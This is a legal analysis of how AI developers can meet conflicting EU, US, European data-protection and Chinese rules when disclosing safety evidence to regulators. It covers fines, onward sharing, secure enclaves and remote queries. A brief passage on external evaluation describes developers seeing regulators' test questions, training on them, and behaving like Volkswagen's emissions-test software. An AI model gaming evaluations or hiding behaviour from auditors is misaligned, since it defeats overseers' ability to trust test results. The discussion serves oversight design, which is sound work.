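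Courts outside the EU tend to consider how likely foreign punishment is. Batchelor and colleagues report that in 2024 the English High Court ordered carmakers to disclose documents because it saw no real risk of prosecution under France's blocking statute. The court added that it would not lightly order a party to break its own country's criminal law. In Aérospatiale (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a foreign blocking statute does not remove an American court's power to order disclosure, though judges should weigh the other country's interests. The US Justice Department expects companies that cite foreign law to prove that it applies and to identify lawful alternatives.

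None of these rulings binds EU judges, but they suggest what evidence a developer should have. A licence refusal, backed by criminal penalties that American authorities actually enforce, is much more convincing than Nuctech's general references to Chinese law.

### "Intentionally or negligently"

Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider only if the provider acted "intentionally or negligently". A developer that withheld the material because it had applied for a US licence and been refused could say that it had no choice.

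The fault requirement probably doesn't protect this developer. EU competition law uses the same words, and in the Schenker case of 2013 the Court of Justice held that a company meets the test if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was anticompetitive, whether or not it knew that it was breaking the law. The Court took a similar approach to GDPR fines in the Deutsche Wohnen case of 2023. A developer that reads a request and holds back ten pages because it was refused a licence knows that its answer is incomplete, so the omission isn't accidental.

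The developer might do better arguing that the law left it no freedom to act. In the Ladbroke Racing case of 1997, the Court of Justice accepted that companies are not responsible for anticompetitive conduct if national legislation requires it and leaves them no alternative. But that defence developed around the laws of EU member states. If it covered every foreign law, any government could release a company from its duties under EU law by passing a statute.

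EU law also recognises force majeure, which covers abnormal and unforeseeable events that a company could not have avoided even with all due care. An American developer can foresee ordinary export controls before it enters the European market. It could make a better case for force majeure if Commerce sent it an "is informed" letter overnight, as happened to Anthropic.

The licence refusal should matter much more when the Commission decides whether to fine the developer and how much. Under Article 101, the Commission "may" fine a provider but doesn't have to. It must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, respect proportionality and take account of commitments under the Code of Practice. Before deciding, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

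A developer would have a good case for a small fine, or none, if it applied for the licence promptly, showed the AI Office the refusal, sent everything else and offered another way to answer the question. A developer that never applied would be in Nuctech's position.

### What each law could cost

A hypothetical American developer has worldwide annual turnover of €20 billion, including €4 billion from the EU. The AI Office requests 40 transcripts of biological tests, but the US government has refused a licence to export them. The table compares the maximum fine for withholding the transcripts with the maximum for sending them. It also shows the fines the developer could face in other disputes under European and Chinese data law.

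| Conduct | Maximum fine for a company | For this developer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing the AI Office's request | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | €600 million |
| Sending the transcripts in breach of the EAR | Civil: about $375,000 per violation, or twice the transaction's value if higher. Criminal: $1 million per violation | About $15 million civil and $40 million criminal |
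| Sending them in breach of the ITAR, if they contain military data | Civil: about $1.27 million per violation, or twice the transaction's value if higher. Criminal: $1 million per violation | About $51 million civil and $40 million criminal |
| Sending personal data abroad in breach of the GDPR | 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher | €800 million |
| Giving a foreign authority data stored in China without approval | 5 million yuan in serious cases | About $700,000 |

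The American figures apply only if the authorities treat each transcript as a separate violation. A filing with a regulator has no sale price, so the fixed amounts would normally apply. The €15 million figure in the AI Act matters only for developers with turnover below €500 million, because 3% of any larger turnover is more than €15 million.

The maximum EU fine could be about ten times the combined maximum American fines under the EAR, so the maximums alone would seem to give the developer more reason to obey the AI Office. But the Commission is very unlikely to impose the maximum for 40 transcripts that the developer tried to get permission to send. A fine of one tenth of the maximum would be €60 million, or 0.3% of turnover, close to the American total.

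The American penalties also go beyond fines. Individuals who wilfully break either set of export rules can go to prison for up to 20 years, and a manager who sent the transcripts after the government had refused a licence could hardly claim not to have known it was illegal. Fines under Article 101, by contrast, fall only on the company. The American authorities can also take away a company's export privileges, which would be very damaging for a developer that runs its models on servers abroad.

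The developer also has reason to withhold the transcripts for now, because it can send them later if a licence arrives or a court orders it to, but can't take them back once the AI Office has read them. It therefore has most reason to obey US export law for these 40 transcripts. This doesn't justify withholding the rest of the file, which it can send without a licence.

The calculation would change if the developer had to withhold most of its safety evidence. The AI Act also lets the Commission restrict a model or require its withdrawal from the EU market. That would probably be disproportionate if only 40 transcripts were withheld, but it might be justified if the AI Office could not tell whether a powerful model was safe. The developer could then lose up to €4 billion in annual revenue, far more than any fine. It still could not lawfully send the evidence, so it would have to either persuade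 the US government to reconsider or stop offering the model in Europe.

When an American state asks for Europeans' conversations, this developer has much more reason to obey the GDPR than to comply with the request. An unlawful transfer could bring a fine of €800 million, while California's maximum for a missing incident report is $1 million per violation.

A Chinese developer of the same size would face the same maximum fine of €600 million in the EU, compared with less than $1 million at home. But it could also lose its Chinese business licence, and if the Chinese authorities had issued an order under the April 2026 regulation, they could restrict its data transfers and stop its managers from leaving the country. The Commission can act only against the company's European assets and sales. A developer with most of its staff and customers in China would therefore probably obey Chinese law,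 even if that meant giving up the European market.

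## Where the information can go after it is handed over

A developer can comply with every law when it files a document and still face a breach months later if the regulator passes the document to somebody else. Permission to disclose usually covers a particular recipient, country and purpose. A US export licence might allow Commission officials, but not an outside expert from Brazil, to read the transcript of a biological test. A legal ground for sending a user's conversations to an agency in California does not automatically cover sending them to a federal agency in Washington.

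### What Article 78 allows

Article 78 of the EU AI Act is the main rule on what the Commission may do with a developer's documents. Its first paragraph binds the Commission, national market surveillance authorities and anyone else "involved in the application" of the Act, so it covers outside experts too (Springlex, *Article 78 Confidentiality*). They must protect trade secrets, including source code, except where the EU's Trade Secrets Directive permits disclosure, for example to expose wrongdoing. The accompanying recital mentions "public and national security interests" without limiting them to those of EU countries (European Commission, *Recital 167*), so a developer could ask the Commission to take American interests into account.

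These duties do not stop authorities from sharing documents with each other inside the EU. Paragraph 4 in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78* preserves their right to exchange information and issue warnings. A national authority investigating a high-risk AI system can also ask the AI Office for information about the system's model that it cannot get from the developer. The Office has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. A file sent to Brussels can therefore reach Cyprus or Malta, neither of which is on the US list of cooperating governments.

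Outside experts who evaluate a model for the Commission must follow Article 78 and the EU treaty rule on professional secrecy, which still applies after their work ends. The Commission can dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information, but the information may already have leaked by then.

Paragraph 5 allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the exchange is necessary, it complies with international and trade agreements, and the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement "guaranteeing an adequate level of confidentiality". The Commission does not appear to have announced such an arrangement for frontier models. The paragraph covers only "regulatory authorities", and it is doubtful that CAISI or the UK's AI Security Institute qualifies, since neither regulates anyone. The paragraph does not require the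 Commission to ask the developer first, or to tell it about the exchange at all.

### Access to the Commission's file

A company that the Commission proposes to fine has a right to see the evidence, which can include other companies' documents. Stanciuc describes proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic as possible this month. If the Commission opened them, it might place one company's answers on the other's file.

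Article 8 of the European Commission's implementing regulation grants access to the case file only after the Commission has sent the company its preliminary findings. The company then receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential passages removed. A small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts working for the company can see the whole unredacted file. They may not show it to their client or use it for anything except the case and related litigation. If one of them joins the company or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end, they must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the file.

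The safeguards are strong by the standards of commercial litigation, but they do not address export law. The company under investigation must name its outside advisers to the Commission, but the regulation does not restrict the advisers' nationality or require anyone to identify them to the developer whose documents they will read. The Commission can withhold a document from the advisers only in "exceptional circumstances", when the harm to the party that submitted it would outweigh the investigated company's right to defend itself. A developer could argue that a breach of US export law counts as such harm.

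Article 9 creates a difficulty for anyone who supplies a document voluntarily, because the regulation treats them as having agreed to this kind of access. An American developer could therefore consent under EU law to a release that its US licence forbids.

Developers also have to defend their confidentiality claims quickly. The Commission can set a deadline for justifying each claim and supplying a redacted version, and may treat the information as not confidential if the developer misses the deadline. If the Commission rejects a claim, the developer has one week to object. The Commission can then order disclosure, but the order cannot take effect until at least a week after it notifies the developer. The developer could ask the General Court to suspend the order in that time, but is very unlikely to get an export licence that quickly.

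Under Regulation 1049/2001, any EU citizen or resident, and any company registered in the EU, can also request documents that the Commission holds, including those it received from others. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security or international relations. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or investigations, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. In competition cases, the EU courts generally presume that disclosing documents from the file would harm commercial interests and investigations. They do not appear to have decided whether the same presumption covers AI Act files, but the reasoning fits those files too. A journalist is therefore unlikely to obtain an unpublished Model Report, but could obtain a redacted part of one.

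### Re-export by the first recipient

US export rules still apply to controlled information abroad, so a Commission official who emails a controlled transcript from Brussels to a regulator in Berlin is re-exporting it under the EAR. This generally requires a licence if sending the transcript directly from the United States to Germany would require one. If the official shows it to a Brazilian expert in Brussels, the same test applies as if it were being sent to Brazil.

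The EAR are more lenient about an organisation's own staff. An organisation that may lawfully receive technology can normally share it without another licence with regular employees who are nationals of certain allied countries, including most EU members. To share it with other employees, the organisation must meet further conditions, such as screening them for risky foreign contacts. An expert the Commission appoints for one evaluation, or a lawyer who reads the file for one case, would probably not count as a regular employee. Under the ITAR, the recipient needs the State Department's approval before passing technical data to any person or country that the original authorisation does not cover.

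The AI Office may also write its own reports from the information it receives. If a report copies controlled laboratory instructions from a transcript, those instructions remain controlled, even in a Commission document. The EAR disregard small amounts of American technology in foreign work, but they measure the amount by value, which makes little sense for a report that is not for sale.

The US government is very unlikely to prosecute the European Commission, so the developer faces more legal risk. The developer is not automatically liable for everything a recipient does later, but it can be liable if it knew when it sent the file that someone without authorisation would read it. The EU's rules on sharing are public, which makes it harder for a developer to claim it did not know.

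### Sharing between governments

Governments can sometimes exchange information that a developer could not send directly. In 2007, the EU and the United States signed an agreement on the security of classified information, and it covers the Commission. Each side must protect the other's classified information about as well as its own, restrict it to people who have clearance and need it, and get written consent before passing it to anyone else.

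If CAISI had a classified assessment of a model, the US government could use this agreement to give it to the AI Office. The agreement does not require either side to share anything, and a developer cannot use it to send secrets on its own authority. AI Office staff and experts without clearance could not read the assessment. The agreement also does not override the Atomic Energy Act's limits on sharing nuclear weapons data.

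Politics may be the larger obstacle. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (Calcara and Meyers, 2026) finds that both the Biden and second Trump administrations did little to consult allies on AI and security. Most of its evidence concerns chips, but it gives little reason to expect regular exchanges of classified test results. It recommends modest steps, including regular dialogue and joint risk assessments.

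National AI institutes also exchange information through an international network, whose members include the EU and Kenya. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way for the British and American institutes to decide what to give the others. They would sort information into three tiers based on whether it includes a company's proprietary material and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security.

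| Tier | Examples | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | Share by default |
| "Gray Area" | Detailed test methods, capability forecasts, evaluation results after a model's release | Decide case by case |
| "High Trust" | Results before release, reports of cyber incidents at developers, model weights | Do not share with the network for now, but perhaps with a trusted ally |

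Thurnherr mainly worries that developers will stop cooperating if an institute shares too much. This is a serious concern for CAISI and the British institute, which depend on voluntary agreements, but less so for the AI Office, which can compel disclosure. The tiers are a sensible guide to risk but not a legal test. For example, a detailed method for testing biological skills falls in the middle tier, yet it may contain technology that needs a US licence to be sent to Kenya, which is not in the Australia Group. The top tier includes much of what the AI Office can demand directly.

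### From state agencies to Washington

SB 53 exempts three kinds of document from California's public records law: incident reports, whistleblowers' reports, and developers' summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may still send incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but they must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. From 2027 the Office must also publish an anonymised annual summary of incidents.

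New York's amended RAISE Act largely follows California's text and appears to share its approach to public records and recipients. In any case, the state's Freedom of Information Law would let an agency withhold trade secrets and details whose release could endanger computer security.

Neither state's list of recipients mentions foreign governments, so these filings raise fewer re-export problems than filings in Brussels. They matter more to European developers, because an incident report that a Paris developer sends to California could reach a federal agency. The developer needs to consider this when it assesses the transfer under the GDPR. The agency could usually rely on an exemption to withhold the report's confidential business information from the public, but it could not use that exemption to withhold the report from Congress.

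### American demands for what companies tell foreign regulators

Congress has also subpoenaed documents from the companies. American authorities have taken several steps since 2025 in response to foreign regulation of US technology companies, but only these subpoenas created a new legal duty to disclose.

| Step | Legal effect on companies |
|---|---|
| House subpoenas, February and November 2025 | A binding duty to produce documents |
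| House letters, March 2026 | A reminder that the subpoenas still apply |
| Federal Trade Commission letters, August 2025 | A warning about an existing consumer protection law |
| US trade office's threat, December 2025 | None; it warned of possible measures against European firms |
| Trade investigation announced in July 2026 | None directly; it could lead to tariffs on the EU |

The House Judiciary Committee is investigating whether foreign governments pressure American companies to remove lawful speech. In February 2025 it subpoenaed Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Rumble, TikTok and X Corp. (House Judiciary Committee, *Chairman Jordan Subpoenas Big Tech for Information on Foreign Censorship*, 2025). That November it subpoenaed OpenAI for its communications with foreign governments about content moderation (MLex, *US House Judiciary Chair Jordan subpoenas OpenAI's communications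 to foreign governments*, 2025). Refusing a valid congressional subpoena can be a crime, although the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute.

The House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the companies had handed over thousands of documents, including communications with the Commission. Jim Jordan, the committee's chairman, then wrote to ten companies, including OpenAI and xAI, after reading that Commission officials were using an encrypted app with self-deleting messages. In his letter to Apple, published by the House Judiciary Committee (2026), he insisted that the company preserve and produce even those messages, along with Apple's internal discussions of what foreign governments had told it. Anthropic received no subpoena in either round and no March letter.

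The subpoenas concern "foreign censorship laws", a phrase that would not naturally cover questions about how a developer protects its weights. It might cover a Model Report's discussion of whether a model could manipulate people on a large scale, which is one of the risks in the Code of Practice. Jordan has complained about rules that limit speech on AI services as well as on social media, according to Bloomberg Law's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025).

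Article 78 does not bind Congress, and the committee has already published two reports based on companies' documents, so a developer that gave it a Model Report could not count on the report staying secret. A harder question would arise if the committee demanded papers that a company had received through access to the Commission's file, because EU law forbids using them for anything but the Commission's case and related litigation. The current subpoenas lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, but the committee could issue new ones in the next Congress.

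Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), sent the August 2025 letters. The agency's press release lists more than a dozen recipients, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Ferguson cited the EU's Digital Services Act and two British laws, but not the AI Act. He warned that censoring Americans or weakening their data security to please a foreign government may be an unfair or deceptive practice under Section 5 of the FTC Act.

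Section 5 applies whether or not a company received the letter. A developer that promised American users it would never give their conversations to a foreign government, and then sent a log to the AI Office, could face an FTC case for deception. The risk would be much lower if its privacy notice had mentioned disclosures to regulators.

US trade measures have so far had other targets. In December 2025, the US trade office threatened fees or restrictions on European services and named Mistral among several European companies (Accounting Today, *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*). In July 2026, US lawmakers asked for a trade investigation into the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act (The Next Web, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). On 24 July, the day after the EU fined Google €890 million, President Trump announced an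 investigation and predicted "a substantial TARIFF" on the EU (Superville and Binkley (2026), *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*).

No American measure in 2026 appears to have targeted the AI Act specifically. A fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could change that, since Trump's complaint was about EU fines on American technology companies in general. The prospect of tariffs might make the Commission more cautious about imposing such a fine, but it would not give either company a legal reason to withhold a document, because a tariff does not prohibit anyone from answering the AI Office.

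## Ways to disclose without breaking another country's law

Complying with one country's disclosure rules does not excuse a developer from another's. Under section 734.12 of the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a person who complies with the EAR must still obey foreign law, and vice versa. No single method satisfies all four kinds of law, so developers usually have to combine several.

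Each method must also give the regulator enough to do its job. For model access, the European Commission requires that no "technical or other constraints" materially impede an appropriate evaluation. "Other" is broad enough to cover a condition in an export licence. The rule does not apply to written answers.

### Sorting documents before a request arrives

A developer can save weeks by recording, when staff write each document, whether it contains controlled technology, classified information or personal data, and in which country the company stores it. Staff can also make documents easy to divide. If a biology report has its scores and conclusions in the main text and its laboratory details in an annex, the company can share the main text while it waits for a licence to share the annex.

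Sorting documents helps with every kind of law and withholds nothing extra from the regulator, as long as the labels are accurate. But staff who fear prosecution may label too much as controlled, and they can't label an incident log until the incident has happened. Labels also go out of date when a government changes its control list. Sorting only identifies the restricted documents, so the developer needs another method to disclose them.

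### Redactions, summaries and anonymised logs

Redactions work best when the developer explains them. When the Commission prepares a case file for others to read, it can ask for a short, non-confidential description of each redacted item. A developer could include similar descriptions in its first filing. A note such as "two laboratory steps removed; technology for producing a listed toxin; US licence applied for on 3 March" would let the AI Office decide whether to wait for the licence.

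This method can satisfy export controls, the GDPR and, if the responsible agency approves the wording, secrecy law. It does little to satisfy Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, which also covers harmless data. It also fails if the regulator specifically asked for the two missing steps.

A summary can replace material that redaction would make unreadable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests using AI to summarise or analyse information too sensitive to share directly. For example, the summary could explain how far a model got with a dangerous task without repeating the instructions.

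The regulator then has to trust whoever produced the summary. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors take a company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect intentional concealment. A regulator that sees only summaries is in roughly that position. Proxy results from unclassified tests have the same weakness. An American reviewer whom both sides trust could help by comparing a random sample of summaries with the originals.

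Anonymising logs mainly solves the GDPR problem, but it also hides whether one person was behind several incidents. Any export controls still apply, because instructions for making a toxin are just as useful without the name of the person who asked for them.

None of these methods would satisfy a Commission decision ordering access to a model, because an evaluator cannot test a model by reading a document about it.

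### Licences obtained in advance

A licence lets the regulator read the original, but the developer should apply for one while it is still testing the model. The developer can't predict exactly what the model will write, so the application should describe a category of information, such as technology for producing listed pathogens, rather than a particular transcript.

A licence also needs to describe its recipients flexibly. Commerce's letter of 26 June 2026, which eased the order on Anthropic's Mythos 5, is a useful model. It exempted "entities identified in Annex A to this letter and their foreign national employees", as quoted by Axios. A licence for the AI Office and its employees would likewise remain valid when staff changed. Outside experts would need their own list, which BIS could update.

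Requiring an export licence delays the regulator and may limit its choice of experts. A licence that excluded one Brazilian specialist would probably not materially impede an evaluation if others could do the work, but one that excluded every outside expert might. Restrictions under other laws also still apply. An export licence does not declassify a secret or provide a legal basis for sending personal data, and a Chinese developer may still find no authority willing to accept its application under Article 36.

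### Inspection on the developer's premises

For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues recommend borrowing methods from other industries. Auditors can work at the company's offices or on monitored devices it issues. In mergers, companies already use "clean rooms", isolated places to examine confidential files, and "clean teams", whose members take no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. These arrangements reduce the risk of theft because the auditors don't take copies away.

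Letting a foreign regulator view controlled material in person can still be an export. BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* defines a release to include "visual or other inspection by a foreign person" that reveals controlled technology or source code. Conversations count too, so a developer whose engineer explains a controlled transcript to a Commission official in San Francisco needs the same authorisation as it would to email the file.

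An inspector who is a US citizen would be easier to admit, but BIS could argue that showing the transcript to someone acting for the Commission releases it to the Commission. The inspector's report would also have to leave out the controlled details.

Inspection does not avoid the other laws either. The GDPR still applies when foreign officials read conversations on a screen. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, which covers "providing" data to a foreign authority, probably applies to showing data on a screen in Hangzhou. A foreign authority may also refuse to travel, as the New York arbitrator did when he rejected inspection in China.

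On-site work is therefore most useful when the main concern is theft or trade secrets. It can satisfy the Commission's access rule, but not if the developer prevents evaluators from using their own tools or taking their results with them.

### Access through a controlled interface

API access exposes less of the model than inspection does, but it still needs safeguards. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks of outside testing, including model theft, stolen passwords and access left on by mistake. It recommends giving evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time. The project, which Google supported, did not cover government regulators, but the same precautions would suit them.

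The legal problem is still that a reply may contain controlled technology. The developer could add a filter to block such replies, but the tester would then be measuring the filter. Brundage and colleagues point out that finding the most harm a model could do requires a version without safeguards. A filter on biological answers would therefore significantly hinder an evaluation of biological risk, but probably not an evaluation of whether the model deceives its users.

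The regulator also has information to protect, including its test questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe a "mutual privacy problem", in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. The evaluator needs to know about the model, and the developer needs assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits. But a developer that watches the test can see the questions and may train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. If the developer promises not to keep logs, an outsider will find that hard to verify.

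Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the cars recognised the official emissions test and made them run more cleanly during it. AI developers would not need software to detect a test, because they usually know when one is taking place. There is also an argument for auditors sharing their methods with developers. After an early outside audit, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known how they were testing.

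One solution is a neutral intermediary that sees all the information and tells each side only what it needs to know. When the Commission has ordered a developer to switch off its logs, the intermediary might also help by keeping a record of what foreign testers received and showing it only to the US authorities. Both sides would have to give up some control, and the Commission might not accept an intermediary that answered to another government.

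### How secure enclaves work

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer chip that encrypts everything it holds in memory, so that even the owner of the machine cannot read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, used one to let evaluators test a model without receiving its weights, while hiding the test questions from the developer. The procedure has five main steps:

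1. The two sides agree on a test, and one of them starts the enclave. Its only extra power is to switch the enclave off.
2. The chip produces a signed "fingerprint" of the software running on it. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed on.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads the questions and the code that analyses the answers.
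4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may hide parts of its own, but the hidden parts can use only approved functions that cannot send data out.
5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to one or both of them. It then shuts down.

The evaluator has to trust the chip's manufacturer, because anyone who obtained the chip's secret keys could forge the fingerprint.

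An early trial of the method in 2024 involved the non-profit OpenMined and staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. It used the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset, both public. By 2026 the method was ready for confidential material. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions that no model had been given before, including some about biological and chemical weapons. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model on its own private questions about harmful content.

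The pilots show that the method works for a small commercial model, but they did not achieve the full guarantee. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code because some of it was proprietary, but it accepted the arrangement. Google also owned the model, supplied the cloud computers and ran the service that verified the enclave, so AVERI had to trust Google more than the method is meant to require. Most of the paper's authors work for Google or OpenMined, although they report these weaknesses.

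*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a design that would avoid the problem of hidden code for some models. If the code that runs the model is public, only the weights have to stay secret. Frontier developers might be reluctant to publish that code because it reveals the model's architecture.

### What enclaves change legally

An enclave in the United States puts a developer in a stronger position than an on-site inspection does, because no foreign person sees the weights. Two smaller problems remain. The evaluator may read unpublished source code during the review, which counts as a release if the code is controlled. The enclave also does not change the legal status of the model's answers. AVERI's staff decrypted and read the answers in the pilot, and if Commission officials did the same after a biology test, they could receive controlled technology.

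The enclave could instead grade the answers automatically and send out only the scores, which are probably not subject to export controls. The AI Office then could not read a surprising answer and decide for itself how dangerous it was. This matters less for a multiple-choice test than for an open-ended one, where experts often disagree about the grade.

An enclave in Europe is harder to assess. The EAR do not generally treat sending properly encrypted technology or software as an export if only the sender and the intended recipient can decrypt it. But the chip must decrypt the weights to run the model, and BIS does not appear to have said whether the exclusion still applies in that case. China's draft rule on installing restricted models on servers abroad has no stated exception for enclaves.

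Exporting the hardware can also require a licence. The pilot with AVERI used an Nvidia H100 chip, and Morrison Foerster report that the US rule of November 2026 added licence requirements for sending advanced chips to Singapore and Brazil, among other countries. A regulator in one of those countries might need US permission to obtain the machine for its own enclave. The rule has an exclusion for qualifying US-headquartered buyers, so renting from an American cloud company could be simpler.

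Enclaves do not yet fully meet the Commission's access rule. The Commission can ask to inspect and change a model's state during a test, but an enclave runs only code that both sides have approved, which effectively gives the developer a veto. Trask and colleagues have also not yet extended the method to the largest models, which need many connected machines. A developer could still propose an enclave for part of an evaluation, since the Commission may invite a provider to suggest other methods before deciding how the provider must share real-time information.

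### Remote queries on logs and training data

With remote queries, the developer keeps the data on its own server, and the regulator sends a question as code and receives only the answer. EleutherAI and OpenMined have used this method to investigate a language model's training data without publishing it.

Answering a regulator's queries without sending the underlying data suits the GDPR well. A Californian agency could query a server in Frankfurt for the number of users who reported a certain fault, and receive only that number, not their conversations. The number is not personal data unless the group is so small that it identifies someone. A series of narrow queries could still reveal facts about one person, so the developer may need to limit them or use differential privacy, which adds small random errors to the answers. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) lists differential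 privacy among the techniques that OpenMined's software uses.

The method is much less useful under Chinese law. An answer calculated in Hangzhou is still data stored in China, so Article 36 would probably apply. The method also works only for questions that the regulator knows to ask. Someone reading 40 conversations might notice a pattern that nobody had thought to count. In an earlier design that Bucknall and colleagues discuss, the developer had to read and approve every query, so it would learn what the regulator was looking for.

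### Transfers between governments

A developer's own government can sometimes send a foreign regulator information that the developer cannot send itself. The US and British testing institutes already work together. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI have worked with both, and that a UK–US partnership on model security has involved deep access to their systems. But neither institute has to share the results with the AI Office.

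In April 2026 the British government said it planned to cooperate on AI security with countries including France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). It also planned to publish in July best practice on evaluating models. Sharing evaluation methods is easier than sharing transcripts, and it would help a regulator that already has access to a model but lacks experience.

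Official channels can work for classified information, which a developer has few other ways to share. They also fit Article 36, under which Chinese authorities handle foreign requests according to treaties or on the basis of reciprocity. But the regulator receives only what the other government chooses to send, and usually cannot check it. A transfer between governments also would not satisfy a Commission order for access to a model, because the provider itself must give that access.

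### Proposals for lasting solutions

Bloomfield and colleagues propose an export exception for biological safety testing, but it would help with regulators only if it also covered the officials who read the results. There is a good case for extending it to allies, because they control many of the same pathogens and need the information to prevent misuse.

The argument against the exception is that every additional reader could leak a dangerous transcript. Requiring audits might reassure BIS about a private laboratory, but that condition would be hard to impose on the European Commission. The exception would also leave in place restrictions on classified information and personal data, as well as those under Chinese law.

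A narrower change would add the Commission by name to the governments that can use License Exception GOV. The same transcript could then go to Brussels as well as to London and Berlin. US officials might object that the Commission could forward the documents to Cyprus and Malta, but it could agree not to. This seems the most practical reform, because it would keep the exception's existing limits. The obstacle is political, since the US government has little reason to help the EU enforce rules it dislikes.

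Bloomfield and colleagues also want guaranteed response times for licence applications. A developer could then tell the AI Office when to expect the missing pages. But officials under time pressure might refuse difficult applications.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and list them in a temporary category of the control list, instead of sending letters to individual companies. Developers could then check the list before promising a regulator access to a model. However, a published control might cover many more models than a letter does.

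Regulators could also make an agreement with each other, which Article 78 of the AI Act already allows. Financial auditing offers an encouraging precedent. For more than a decade, China prevented American inspectors from fully examining the audit papers of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2022, after Congress threatened to remove those companies from US stock exchanges, the two sides agreed to inspections in Hong Kong.

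That agreement took years and a credible threat to a large group of companies. An AI agreement would also need the right signatories. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation cannot waive export controls, so BIS and the State Department would have to issue authorisations alongside any deal. No agreement between regulators could override the Atomic Energy Act or the GDPR.

Independent auditors could reduce the need for such agreements. Under the system Brundage and colleagues propose, an American auditor could examine everything and give foreign regulators its conclusions. If a company denied access without adequate justification, the auditor would assume the worst. A refused export licence should count as adequate justification, but a failure to apply for one should not.

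The AI Office would receive the auditor's opinion instead of the evidence, though, and the developer might be paying the auditor. The Commission's independence rules might prevent it from appointing such an auditor for an Article 92 evaluation. Brundage and colleagues also say that the two highest levels of assurance are not yet feasible.

### Which information each law restricts

The table shows the usual result for a commercial model. The columns for US export controls and secrecy laws cover an American developer reporting to the AI Office. The data protection column covers a European developer reporting to a regulator outside the EEA, and the Chinese column covers a developer in Hangzhou sending unpublished material to the AI Office.

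API access is free of US export controls unless testers obtain controlled biological instructions or BIS sends the developer a letter. US law on exporting model weights is unsettled, so a developer should ask before sending them. Secrecy laws can block a report of an incident that happened during a classified test. They can also block any item containing classified information that the developer cannot remove. The Chinese entry for evaluation results reflects the draft ban on exporting some technology for generating malicious code.

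| Information | US export controls | Secrecy laws | EU data protection law | Chinese approval rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive documentation | Normally free | Normally free | Normally free | Needs permission |
| Evaluation results with sample transcripts | Free after editing | Free after editing | Normally free | Potentially blocked |
| Security measures | Normally free | Free after editing | Normally free | Needs permission |
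| Incident reports | Free after editing | Potentially blocked | Free after editing | Needs permission |
| Access to a running model | Normally free | Normally free | Normally free | Normally free |
| Source code or model weights | Needs permission | Normally free | Normally free | Needs permission |
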